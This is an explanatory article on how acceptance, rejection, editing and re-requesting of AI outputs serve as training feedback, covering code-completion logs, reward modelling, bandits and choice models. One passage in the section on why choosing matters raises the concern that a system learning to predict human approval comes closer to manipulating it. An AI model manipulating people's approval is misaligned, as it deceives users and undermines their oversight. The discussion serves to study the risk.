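# What accepting and rejecting AI outputs reveals about human goals

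## What people do with AI outputs, and why it counts as feedback

People who use an AI system keep some of what it produces and discard the rest. A programmer accepts one suggested line of code and ignores the next, and a student copies one paragraph of a chatbot's five-paragraph answer. Researchers and companies treat these choices as evidence of what people want. The *selection signal* is the record of what a person adopted, discarded, edited or asked for again. Machine-learning engineers care about this signal because they can train on it. AI safety researchers ask how much a system could learn about people and their goals only from their choices among its outputs.

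Code completion is the simplest example of this. In Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, a model predicts the programmer's next edit every time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can insert by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

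Say a programmer is writing a function to average a month of rainfall readings, and the editor offers a line that divides the total by the number of readings. The programmer can do several things with it, and most of them have more than one possible meaning:

- Press Tab and carry on. Most likely the line was right. It could also have been close enough, or the programmer never read it.
- Type the same line out by hand. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, call this a slow accept. The programmer may have had the line in mind already.
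- Press Tab, then change part of it. Some of the line was useful, and the edit marks the part that wasn't.
- Press Tab, then delete it. Perhaps the line looked good until it sat next to the rest of the code.
- Type something else, or press Escape. GitHub Copilot, another completion tool, treats both as a rejection, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2022). The line may have been wrong, or it may have arrived while the programmer was thinking about something else.
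- Ask again. Something was missing, and the person still expects the system to be able to supply it.

People respond in much the same ways to coding agents, which make whole sets of changes on their own. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

What counts as accepting or rejecting a suggestion depends partly on how researchers classify it. Hutchison and colleagues logged 55 students in a first-year programming course. On average, a student accepted 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and then modified 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The researchers count modified suggestions as rejections, which puts acceptances at about 25% of the total. Counting them as acceptances would raise the figure to about 49%. *Insights from the Usage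 of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports a similar gap for a tool that completes automation scripts. Users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but only 49.1% on a stricter measure, which the team adopted because users can delete or heavily modify what they have just accepted. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, count a request for another suggestion as a rejection of the last one. They also count 30 seconds of inactivity as a rejection, even if the programmer has only stepped away.

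### Implicit and explicit feedback

A programmer presses Tab to get the suggested code, and any information this gives the model's developers is a by-product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of evidence about preferences by their purpose. *Implicit feedback* comes from things people do for another purpose, such as copying an answer into a report. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement given deliberately, such as a thumbs-up.

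Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but there is little of it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Implicit feedback accumulates without users having to rate anything, and it includes behavior they barely notice. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read chatbot answers. With this data, a model's accuracy at predicting which answer a worker preferred rose from 55% to 64%. Guessing would get about 50%, so mouse movements and gaze help but are a weak signal.

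The main defect of implicit feedback is that inaction is hard to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The fact that someone didn't copy a response is therefore poor evidence that they disliked it.

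Follow-up messages are hard to classify as explicit or implicit feedback. "No, in millimetres" contains a judgement on the last answer, but the person wrote it to get a better one. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat such messages in chat logs as implicit feedback, which seems right, since the purpose is to get on with the task. *UPSHIFT* (2026) explicitly assumes that when a user steps in to correct a model, the next response should on average be worth more to that user than the last. In any given case, the model may misunderstand the correction or the user may change their mind, and many follow-ups are simply the next step in the job.

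### Rewards and policies

To train a model on acts like these, an engineer has to turn them into numbers. The *reward* is a number that represents how much a person values an output. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of Cursor's reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the editor shows nothing. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to pick its output. Cursor's policy is the model behind the Tab key, which determines whether to suggest anything and what to suggest.

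If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns an average reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Showing nothing earns zero. A policy that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and hold it back otherwise. Cursor's engineers chose the reward values to produce that threshold, though the reward they use in practice also accounts for the suggestion's size. The reward is a fairly crude stand-in for value, since nobody measured how glad the programmer was to have the line.

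Sometimes there is no user action to score, for instance because no user has seen the answer yet. Developers then use a *reward model*, a model trained to predict the reward from the request and the output. A reward model trained on copying would tend to give a high score to a new answer that resembles the ones people copied.

### What an acceptance is compared with

Accepting an output gives feedback only on the output the person saw. This is called *bandit feedback*, after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler who plays one machine learns what it pays and nothing about the others. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest built on this principle. Each competing program received German sentences, mostly from product descriptions, and returned one English translation of each. It then got a single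 score for that translation, computed by a formula in place of a real user. The program never saw the correct translation or learned what a different attempt would have scored. Sokolov and colleagues note that feedback in such a setting can be as weak as a yes or a no.

A Tab press on the rainfall line is likewise evidence only about that line. The model might also have been able to produce a better one, which first checks whether the month has any readings, but the log contains nothing about it. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes two problems this causes for anyone who trains on old logs. The data over-represent whatever the earlier system favoured, and they lack feedback on everything else.

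*Preference feedback*, by contrast, indicates that one output is better than another, as when a chatbot displays two answers side by side and the user picks the left one. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is also a comparison, even though only one suggestion is on the screen, because the programmer could have written the line themselves. Economists call this alternative to accepting an offer the *outside option*. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the general rule, using a shopper on a website as its example: if someone rejects an item from a set of options, they prefer at least one other item in the set. If the options are "take the suggestion" and "write it yourself", pressing Tab shows that the programmer preferred taking the suggestion at that moment, given the effort involved.

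What an acceptance shows about a suggestion's quality depends heavily on how much effort the programmer would need to write the line without it. An expert who could type the line in three seconds and a beginner who would have to look up the syntax may both press Tab, but the beginner might accept a much worse line. This comparison also doesn't solve the bandit problem, because it relates the suggestion to what the programmer would have done, not to the other lines the model could have written.

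Rejections are also hard to interpret because the user may have preferred no suggestion at all. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives two plausible reasons for a rejection, which probably overlap considerably: the model had no good suggestion, or the user didn't want one at that moment. Even a rejected suggestion can be useful. A suggestion with the right function call but the wrong arguments may remind a programmer of the function's name, but the log will still show a failure.

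### Why the choosing matters

A company that sells a coding tool can use what people do with its outputs as free training data. In AI safety, this kind of feedback is more contested. Some researchers would like to build *narrow solvers*, AI systems for a restricted class of technical problems such as circuit design, and keep them from learning about people, partly because a system that can predict human approval is closer to being able to manipulate it. But somebody has to choose among the solutions. If engineers keep discarding circuit layouts that they find hard to read, their choices contain information about engineers as well as about circuits. Whether that matters depends on whether the information gets back to the system and what the system can learn from it.

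Information about what people do with AI outputs can get back to models by three routes. Within a session, a person's reactions become part of the text the model uses to produce its next output. Developers also collect logs of what people accepted and rejected and use them to retrain the model. Finally, people publish the outputs they kept, in code repositories or on web pages, where developers of later models collect them as training data.

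### Predicting acceptance and knowing goals

Two questions recur throughout this subject and are easily confused. The first is whether a system can predict what people will accept. The second is whether a system that can do this has also learned what they want.

Whether developers will accept an AI's code suggestions is largely predictable. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 66,000 logged interactions from 113 developers at a large technology company to build a small neural network that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. On data balanced between acceptances and rejections, the network was right 92% of the time. Its twelve inputs cover the developer's recent habits, the project's history and the version of the editor, which roughly tracks the version of the AI model behind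 it. None of them describes the suggestion itself. Among the most useful were the editor version and the share of past suggestions the developer had accepted. Jiang and colleagues note that the factor they consider most critical, whether the code matches what the developer is trying to do, can't be observed before the suggestion appears.

Al Awad and colleagues put a similar idea into daily use. Their filter monitors behavior such as typing speed, pauses and movement between files, without reading code, and blocks a suggestion when those signals are unfavorable. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% before the filter to 34.2% after. The size of the gain is uncertain, because only nine developers used the tool regularly and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that they were getting used to it. An increase is easy to believe, though, because a tool that interrupts people when they have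 time to look will get more acceptances, whatever they are building.

So a system can predict acceptance well without any information about what the code is for. Acceptances may still carry information about goals, though. Both teams left out the content of the suggestions, and a model that reads the code, as Cursor's does, may well pick up more. Jackson and colleagues assume that their model has formed some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, and they leave the details to training. Still, their simplified reward requires only that estimate.

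GitHub built the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, then concluded that focusing heavily on that number could favour a large volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company now also optimises for the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep. This is a better proxy for what programmers want, though it still measures only what they did.

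A colleague who knew exactly what the programmer wanted could also fail to predict what the programmer would accept, for example when the phone rang and a good line went unread. The colleague's understanding would show in new cases. Someone who understood what the rainfall function was for would suggest checking for a month with no readings before the programmer had ever accepted such a check, even if the programmer ignored most suggestions. A high acceptance rate can't establish that a system can do this, because a system that had learned only the programmer's habits could have one too.

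## How an acceptance is turned into evidence about preferences

A log can show that a programmer pressed Tab, but to infer what the programmer wants, a system also needs an assumption about how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one that covers many of the ways people react to machines. They treat each reaction as a choice among options and assume that people tend to pick options with outcomes they value. They study robots, so an outcome is a *trajectory*, the full sequence of a robot's movements over a fixed period.

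The first step is to identify the *choice set*, the options the person chose from. If a researcher shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, the choice set is those two trajectories. If someone demonstrates a task by guiding a robot's arm, the choice set is implicit and includes every movement they could have made.

Some options, such as telling a robot to avoid the rug, aren't trajectories and have no reward of their own. The *grounding function* therefore maps each option to a trajectory, or to a range of trajectories with a probability for each. Jeon and colleagues map "Avoid the rug" to all the routes that stay off the rug, with equal probability.

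The *noisy choice model* then gives the probability that the person picks option *c*:

P(*c*) = exp(β · *r*(*c*)) / (the sum of exp(β · *r*) over every option in the choice set)

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of the outcome that *c* stands for, or the average reward if *c* stands for several outcomes. The rationality parameter β determines how reliably people pick what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. At β = 1, a person picks an option about 2.7 times as often as an alternative worth one unit less.

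Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. If a researcher knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula gives the distribution of choices that assumes nothing further. A larger shortfall means a lower β. The formula is therefore a sensible default, but the derivation doesn't show that real people's mistakes follow it.

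The last step is a Bayesian update, which uses the formula to infer the person's rewards from their choice. The system begins with a probability for each hypothesis about the rewards. It multiplies each one by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If several choices are independent once the rewards are fixed, the system can multiply in the probability of each choice, even when the choices are of different kinds.

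### Switching a robot off, praising it and punishing it

Jeon and colleagues treat a person's response to a robot's off switch as a choice between two trajectories, even though the person can only press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot's movements so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the period. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. A press therefore indicates that the person preferred the trajectory that stops early.

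Reward and punishment have a less obvious grounding, in which praise stands for what the robot did and punishment stands for what the person *expected* it to do, which may never have happened. Jeon and colleagues chose this grounding because people judge a learner against their expectations, which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed with a virtual dog. Crowd workers had to train the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and they rated each step from −50 to 50. In the final round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Its first step received an average rating of 9.8 from workers whose dog had previously cut across the forbidden squares, −18.3 from those whose dog had always taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route. Individual ratings varied a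 lot, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is probably ambiguous in the same way. The answer may be bad, or the user may have come to expect better ones.

### Accepting, discarding, editing and asking again

Jeon and colleagues don't discuss code suggestions or chatbot answers, but they offer their recipe for kinds of feedback that nobody has modelled yet. Applied to the four acts in a selection signal, it gives something like this:

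| Act | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept the output, or take the outside option | Accepting stands for work that includes the output as it is. The outside option stands for whatever the person would have done without it. |
| Discard | The same two options | The same two outcomes. The person chose the second, which the system often can't observe. |
| Edit | Keep the output as it is, or change it | Each option stands for the resulting text. Changing it also costs the effort of editing. |
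| Ask again | Accept, take the outside option, or request another output | Asking stands for the range of outputs the system might produce next, minus the time spent waiting and reading. |

Discarding an output resembles pressing the off switch, because both stop something the machine proposed. But it is easy to see that a robot has stopped, while the log may not record what a programmer does after discarding a suggestion. In that respect discarding is closer to punishment, because the person compared the output with an alternative that only they knew about.

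An edit is better evidence of what a user prefers than an acceptance alone. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from edits. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original, or to reduce the amount of editing users do. The table uses the second, which requires the least of the user because the edited text only has to be better than the original. People often fix part of a draft and leave the rest, so a model that imitates the edited text will copy the remaining faults. *Coactive learning*, an older approach described in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), is based on the same observation. The user supplies a slightly improved result, which need not be the best one.

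Misra and colleagues also connect edits to the noisy choice model. They assume that users change text A into text B more often than B into A if B is closer to what an ideal policy would write. From this they derive the two-option version of the model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model.

Some people edit drafts that already suit them, which makes their edits misleading evidence of what they prefer. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) describes the same problem in an experiment where GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, played the part of the user. When the researchers had it edit drafts directly, it always made changes, even to drafts that already met the preference it was supposed to represent. They had to add an earlier step in which GPT-4 decided whether the draft needed editing.

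Asking again is the hardest of the four acts to interpret, because it depends on what the person believes about the system. Two people might want the same thing from a chatbot, but the one with less faith in it would give up instead of asking again.

The choice between these acts is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call it *meta-choice* and tested it with a simulated robot crossing a grid that contained lava. The simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. If the person switched it off when a correction was possible, the robot could be more confident that lava was bad, since every available correction went through lava. Similarly, a user who discards a plan they could easily have edited probably thought it wasn't worth saving. But when the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random, a robot that treated the choice as evidence learned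 worse rewards. The same problem would arise if a user discarded plans because they had never noticed the edit button.

### A worked example

Suppose a haulage company's AI route planner proposes a cheap plan that requires night driving. The planner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the user. Under the first, the user cares only about cost and values the plan at 2. Under the second, the user dislikes night work and values it at −1. Under both, rejecting the plan means doing without one, which is worth 0. β is 1.

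The user who cares only about cost accepts with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) ≈ 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88. Replacing 2 with −1 gives a probability of about 0.27 for the user who dislikes night work.

Now the user rejects the plan. The probability of this was 0.12 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second. Since the hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability that the user dislikes night work is now 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. If the user rejects a second plan of the same kind, and the two rejections are independent, this probability rises to 0.97. If the user had accepted the first plan instead, it would have fallen to 0.23.

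These figures depend on β, which the planner cannot infer from a single rejection. One rejection raises the probability to only 0.70 at β = 0.5, but to above 0.99 at β = 3, because a person that consistent would almost never reject a plan they liked. The figures also depend on there being only two hypotheses, so the planner would treat a user who rejected the plan because it used a toll road as someone who dislikes night work.

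### When the system misjudges the choice set

Suppose a colleague had already sent the user a plan worth 3 to either kind of user. The user can now choose the planner's plan, the colleague's plan, or neither. Someone who cares only about cost would reject the planner's plan with probability 0.74, and someone who dislikes night work would reject it with probability 0.98. One rejection should raise the probability of "dislikes night work" from 0.50 to 0.57. A planner that doesn't account for the colleague's plan will still calculate 0.86.

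More data can make this worse. Suppose the colleague sends a plan every day, and over ten days the user rejects seven of the planner's night-driving plans and accepts three. A planner that leaves out the colleague's plans will calculate odds of about 9,300 to 1 that the user dislikes night work. With those plans in the choice set, the same ten decisions give odds of about 480 to 1 that the user cares only about cost. The three acceptances cause the reversal, because someone who dislikes night work would hardly ever choose a night plan over the colleague's better one.

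Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated a person who demonstrates a route across a grid with lava on it, and a robot that may be wrong about which routes the person could have chosen. They measured the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. The damage depended on the type of error:

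- The robot's list contained all of the person's options and some extra ones, including the best route of all. The average loss was 0.23.
- The best route was on the robot's list but not open to the person, and the person also had options that the robot had left out. The average loss was 2.06.

In the second case, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants, for example that they like long walks through lava. A few runs with very large losses produced most of the average loss, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small, though they tested this only on small grids with mostly random choice sets.

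Freedman and colleagues left out cases in which the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot would detect this and could fall back on a safe policy. The route planner could not detect it if it received only "accepted" or "rejected", because it would get the same signal whether the user took the colleague's plan or no plan.

A larger choice set would still help the planner. If the planner allows for a 30% chance that a colleague has already sent a plan worth 3, one rejection raises the probability of "dislikes night work" to 0.73 instead of 0.86. However, someone has to estimate that 30%, and the planner's own log of rejections is a poor source for the estimate.

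### Choosing what to show next

The planner also chooses what to propose next, which determines what it can learn. After two rejections, the planner in the original example would estimate about a 28% chance that the user accepts another night-driving plan. If it estimates a higher chance for a daytime plan and always proposes the plan most likely to be accepted, it will never propose night driving again. If the real reason for both rejections was a colleague's plan, nothing in the later data will correct the planner's mistake.

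*Contextual bandits* are algorithms for this problem. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes one that picks articles for Yahoo's front page. The algorithm uses information about each visitor and the available articles to choose one article to show. It receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, then updates its estimates. Because it gets feedback only on the article it shows, an article with a low estimate may be a good one that has been shown too few times, and the algorithm has to show it to find out.

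The simplest remedy is to show a random option some small fraction of the time. Li and colleagues used a more selective method, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate and shows the article with the highest total. An article with little data gets a wide margin, so it can be shown despite a mediocre estimate. The margin shrinks as data accumulate. On records of more than 33 million events, this method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored information about visitors and articles. The drawback of either method is that some visitors see an article they don't want so that the algorithm can choose better for later visitors.

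*Duelling bandits* learn from comparisons between two options. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, designed them for search engines. People tend to click the top results whether or not they are relevant, so raw clicks are a poor measure of quality. A search engine can instead mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and count which method's results attract more clicks. Their algorithm tests its current ranking method against a slightly altered version and moves towards the altered version if that wins. In simulations, they calculated the probability of winning with a common rule, the two-option noisy choice model.

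Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, study how to find the best option in a fixed list. Their algorithm compares a current favourite with all the others, drops any that are clearly worse, and replaces the favourite if another option clearly beats it. They measure how much users lose while the algorithm learns, roughly as the share of users who would have preferred the best option to the ones on display. Some loss is unavoidable at first, because the algorithm can't identify the best option without showing some worse ones.

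A system that shows two answers side by side at least has a record of which options it displayed. But a user who has to pick one may dislike both, and the comparison can't show this because it leaves out the outside option of choosing neither.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) chooses the pairs more carefully. A language model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and a hundred variants of a reward model predict which answer would win in each possible pair. The algorithm then requests a choice between the two answers on which the variants disagree most. For one question about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched conventional training on 200,000. Some of that gain came from updating the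 model as choices arrived rather than from the selection of pairs.

Asghari and colleagues choose answers for the information a comparison will give, and don't require either answer to be good. Paid raters may not mind, but someone trying to get work done would. In *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) balance information against quality when fitting an AI agent's persona, a description of its style and behaviour, to an individual user. One of the two answers always comes from the persona with the highest estimated value. For the other, the algorithm picks a persona with a small expected loss and a large expected gain in information. After ten comparisons per request, a simulated judge preferred the final answer to one written without a chosen persona 83.6% of the time, against 79.3% for the best competing method.

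Both teams simulated the users who made the choices. Asghari and colleagues generated choices with the noisy choice model, as Mao and colleagues did in one of their two tests. Users simulated this way never ignored both answers or already had an answer from a colleague, as real users may, so learning from real users is likely to be slower.

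## What the record leaves out: silence, inattention and unseen options

Unlike simulated users, who always choose, real users often do nothing with an answer, accept one without reading it, or never see the one they would have wanted. Developers who treat a log of acceptances as a list of likes and dislikes will therefore train a model on mistakes.

### Liking an answer and acting on it

Wang and colleagues describe the problem with a short equation:

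Y = Y* × T

Y is what the log contains: 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 if not. Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer. T is 1 if the user was disposed to act visibly on it, and the *propensity* is the probability of that, whether or not they like the answer. A copy appears only if Y* and T are both 1, so there are four groups of answers:

| Liked it? | Disposed to act? | In the log | Example |
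|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Copy | A student pastes a date into an essay. |
| No | Yes | Nothing | The student wanted a date to paste, but this one looks wrong. |
| Yes | No | Nothing | Someone enjoys a chat about a film and closes the window. |
| No | No | Nothing | Someone finds the chat dull and closes the window. |

The log shows when someone definitely liked an answer, but it can't show that anyone disliked one, because the last three groups look the same in it. Counting silence as dislike is easy, but it mislabels everyone who enjoyed the chat about the film. This does the most damage in open conversation, where people rarely copy anything. A reward model trained this way would give higher scores to answers that look like facts to paste.

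Suppose users copy 30 of every 100 answers. At least three quite different situations would produce this log:

| Answers liked | Propensity | Liked but not copied |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 30 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 30% | 70 |

A developer who counts silence as dislike would be right in the second case and wrong about all 70 uncopied answers in the third. The table is also based on the assumption that liking and acting are independent for a given request and answer, which is doubtful because people who are delighted with an answer are presumably more likely to do something with it.

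### Estimating both factors

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a language model that stays fixed. One estimates the probability that the user liked an answer, and the other estimates the propensity.

Each training step begins by sorting the answers into the four groups. A copied answer belongs to the first, where the user liked the answer and was disposed to act. An uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three, so the method uses its current estimates to give each a probability. If those estimates are 60% for liking and 50% for propensity, the chances are 3/7 that the user liked the answer but wasn't disposed to act, 2/7 that they were disposed to act but disliked it, and 2/7 that neither was true. The method then trains the liking network as though the answer were 3/7 liked and 4/7 disliked, and the propensity network as though the user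 had been disposed to act with probability 2/7.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average the networks get the same training signal as if developers could see what every user liked. But the group probabilities are correct only if the estimates of liking and propensity are correct, and the method is supposed to produce those estimates.

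The 30% copy rate fits more than one pair of estimates. If the starting estimates are that people like 60% of answers and copy 50% of the ones they like, then out of 100 answers, the 30 copied ones count as liked and the 70 uncopied ones each count as 3/7 liked, which adds another 30. The new estimate of liking is still 60%. Estimates of 30% and 100%, or 100% and 30%, would also stay the same. The choice between these pairs has to depend on something other than the copy rate, such as the starting values or the patterns that are easiest for the networks to learn across many answers.

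To test the method, Wang and colleagues took three datasets that already had explicit labels, simulated which answers users would copy, and trained reward models on the simulated copies. They then compared the models' predictions with the true labels. The table gives R², roughly the share of the variation in the labels that a model's predictions account for:

| Dataset and label | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
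|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score from GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from no longer counting silence as dislike. Several older methods also avoid this, and ImplicitRM does only slightly better than the best of them. Both of its parts still help. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the researchers made the method assume that no uncopied answer was liked, and to 0.65 when they stopped it from learning propensities. They also used the reward models to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the chatbot scored 0.93 for safety when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.84 when trained with the model that counted silence as dislike.

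All the users in these experiments were simulated. They acted with probability 1 if they liked an answer and 0.5 if they didn't, and the researchers adjusted the share of liked answers that produced a copy. Acting therefore depended on liking, although the method's derivation assumes that it doesn't. It didn't vary with the type of question, although such variation was the reason for estimating propensities. The results are good evidence that counting silence as dislike is damaging, but much weaker evidence that ImplicitRM can distinguish an enjoyable conversation from a dull one when nobody copies from either.

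### When silence becomes a rejection

Many training methods need rejections as well as acceptances, so somebody has to decide when doing nothing counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team behind the AI training framework modified a code-completion plugin. The plugin reports an acceptance when the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

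Al Awad and colleagues set their limit at 30 seconds, so a suggestion that a programmer studies for 15 seconds and then accepts counts as rejected under one rule and accepted under the other.

A ten-second limit is probably long enough for most short suggestions. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of 21 programmers using Copilot, those who checked a suggestion before accepting it took about four seconds on average. But the times varied widely, and the limit would tend to cut off the suggestions that need the most thought. RLinf's experiment can't show how much this matters, because the team had too few real users and used a language model to score the suggestions instead.

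Whether a programmer rejects a suggestion also depends on what they were doing when it appeared. The 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each moment. They accepted 80% of suggestions when they were checking the one on screen, but only 12% when they were thinking about what to write next and 7% when they were writing new code. Some of this difference may come from the suggestions themselves, since people are more likely to stop and check one that looks promising.

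Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used the same labels to see how much the ordinary log was missing. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time. Adding the programmer's own account of what they were doing, which ordinary logs don't contain, raised its accuracy to 83.6%.

Timing can also lead developers to reject a suggestion. The company that supplied the data for Jiang and colleagues also passed on feedback from its developers. Several said they rejected suggestions because they came too often and broke their concentration, and one blamed slowness. A model that learns from these rejections will count them as evidence against the code.

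### Accepting first and checking later

Acceptances are also less informative than they look, because the log records the same Tab press whether or not the programmer has checked the suggestion. The programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, which the study calls deferring thought. They might want to see the code with syntax highlighting, or wait for the next few lines before judging the whole. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting.

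Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, and much of it happened after users had accepted them. When users accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it, they spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking it before pressing Tab and 15.2 seconds in total, counting later checks. A company that measured only the time before the Tab press would badly underestimate how long users spend checking its suggestions.

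People who use coding agents also have to approve actions, such as running a command or reading a file, but an approved command is weak evidence that anyone wanted it to run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

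*Reading Between the Lines* recommends counting the suggestions that are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes. Like GitHub's count of retained characters, this measure excludes many hasty acceptances, but code can also remain because nobody looked at it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found signs of this in almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, recorded by open-source developers who agreed to make their logs public. Developers committed 59.4% of the code that agents wrote, meaning they saved it to the project's history, and deleted most of the rest. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its output, against 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have been better targeted in those sessions, or the developers may have been less careful. Less care seems to explain at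 least part of the difference, because the almost wholly agent-written code introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the shared code.

Survival over months is even harder to interpret, because the result can depend on how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code after projects had accepted them. They compared agents' lines with human ones in 88 analyses, which varied in choices such as whether to count lines or blocks of lines and whether renaming a variable counts as a change. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, these choices rarely changed the direction of the result, and the code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on them. Of 22 analyses that compared code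 across projects, 15 found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three still found this once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project often changing together. None of the comparisons within projects found a difference. Anyone who uses later deletion as a sign of dislike would have to make the same choices, and could train a model on an effect that depends on them.

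### Suggestions that nobody saw

Since checking takes time, a tool can help programmers by showing fewer suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues work out when a suggestion is worth showing. If writing the code by hand takes longer than fixing an accepted suggestion, the probability of acceptance should be at least:

(time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write by hand − time to fix an accepted suggestion)

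If checking takes 7 seconds, writing takes 30, fixing takes 5 and there is no wait, the threshold is 7/25, or 28%. In practice, the researchers couldn't predict checking times well from the logs, so they built a filter that uses only the predicted probability of acceptance. One model predicts acceptance before the tool generates anything. If that prediction is too uncertain, the tool generates a suggestion and a second model makes a new prediction using the suggestion's content.

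They tested the filter on logs from 535 programmers. At one setting it would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. But programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, so even a small share of wrongly hidden suggestions is a sizable share of the accepted ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide 529, including 46 of the 225 that programmers accepted, or about one in five. A more cautious setting, which hides a quarter of all suggestions, would lose about 6% of the accepted ones.

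The acceptance rate would still rise at the first setting. Mozannar and colleagues estimate the new rate at 45.6% but expect that to be too high. Subtracting the 46 lost acceptances gives 179 out of 471, or 38%.

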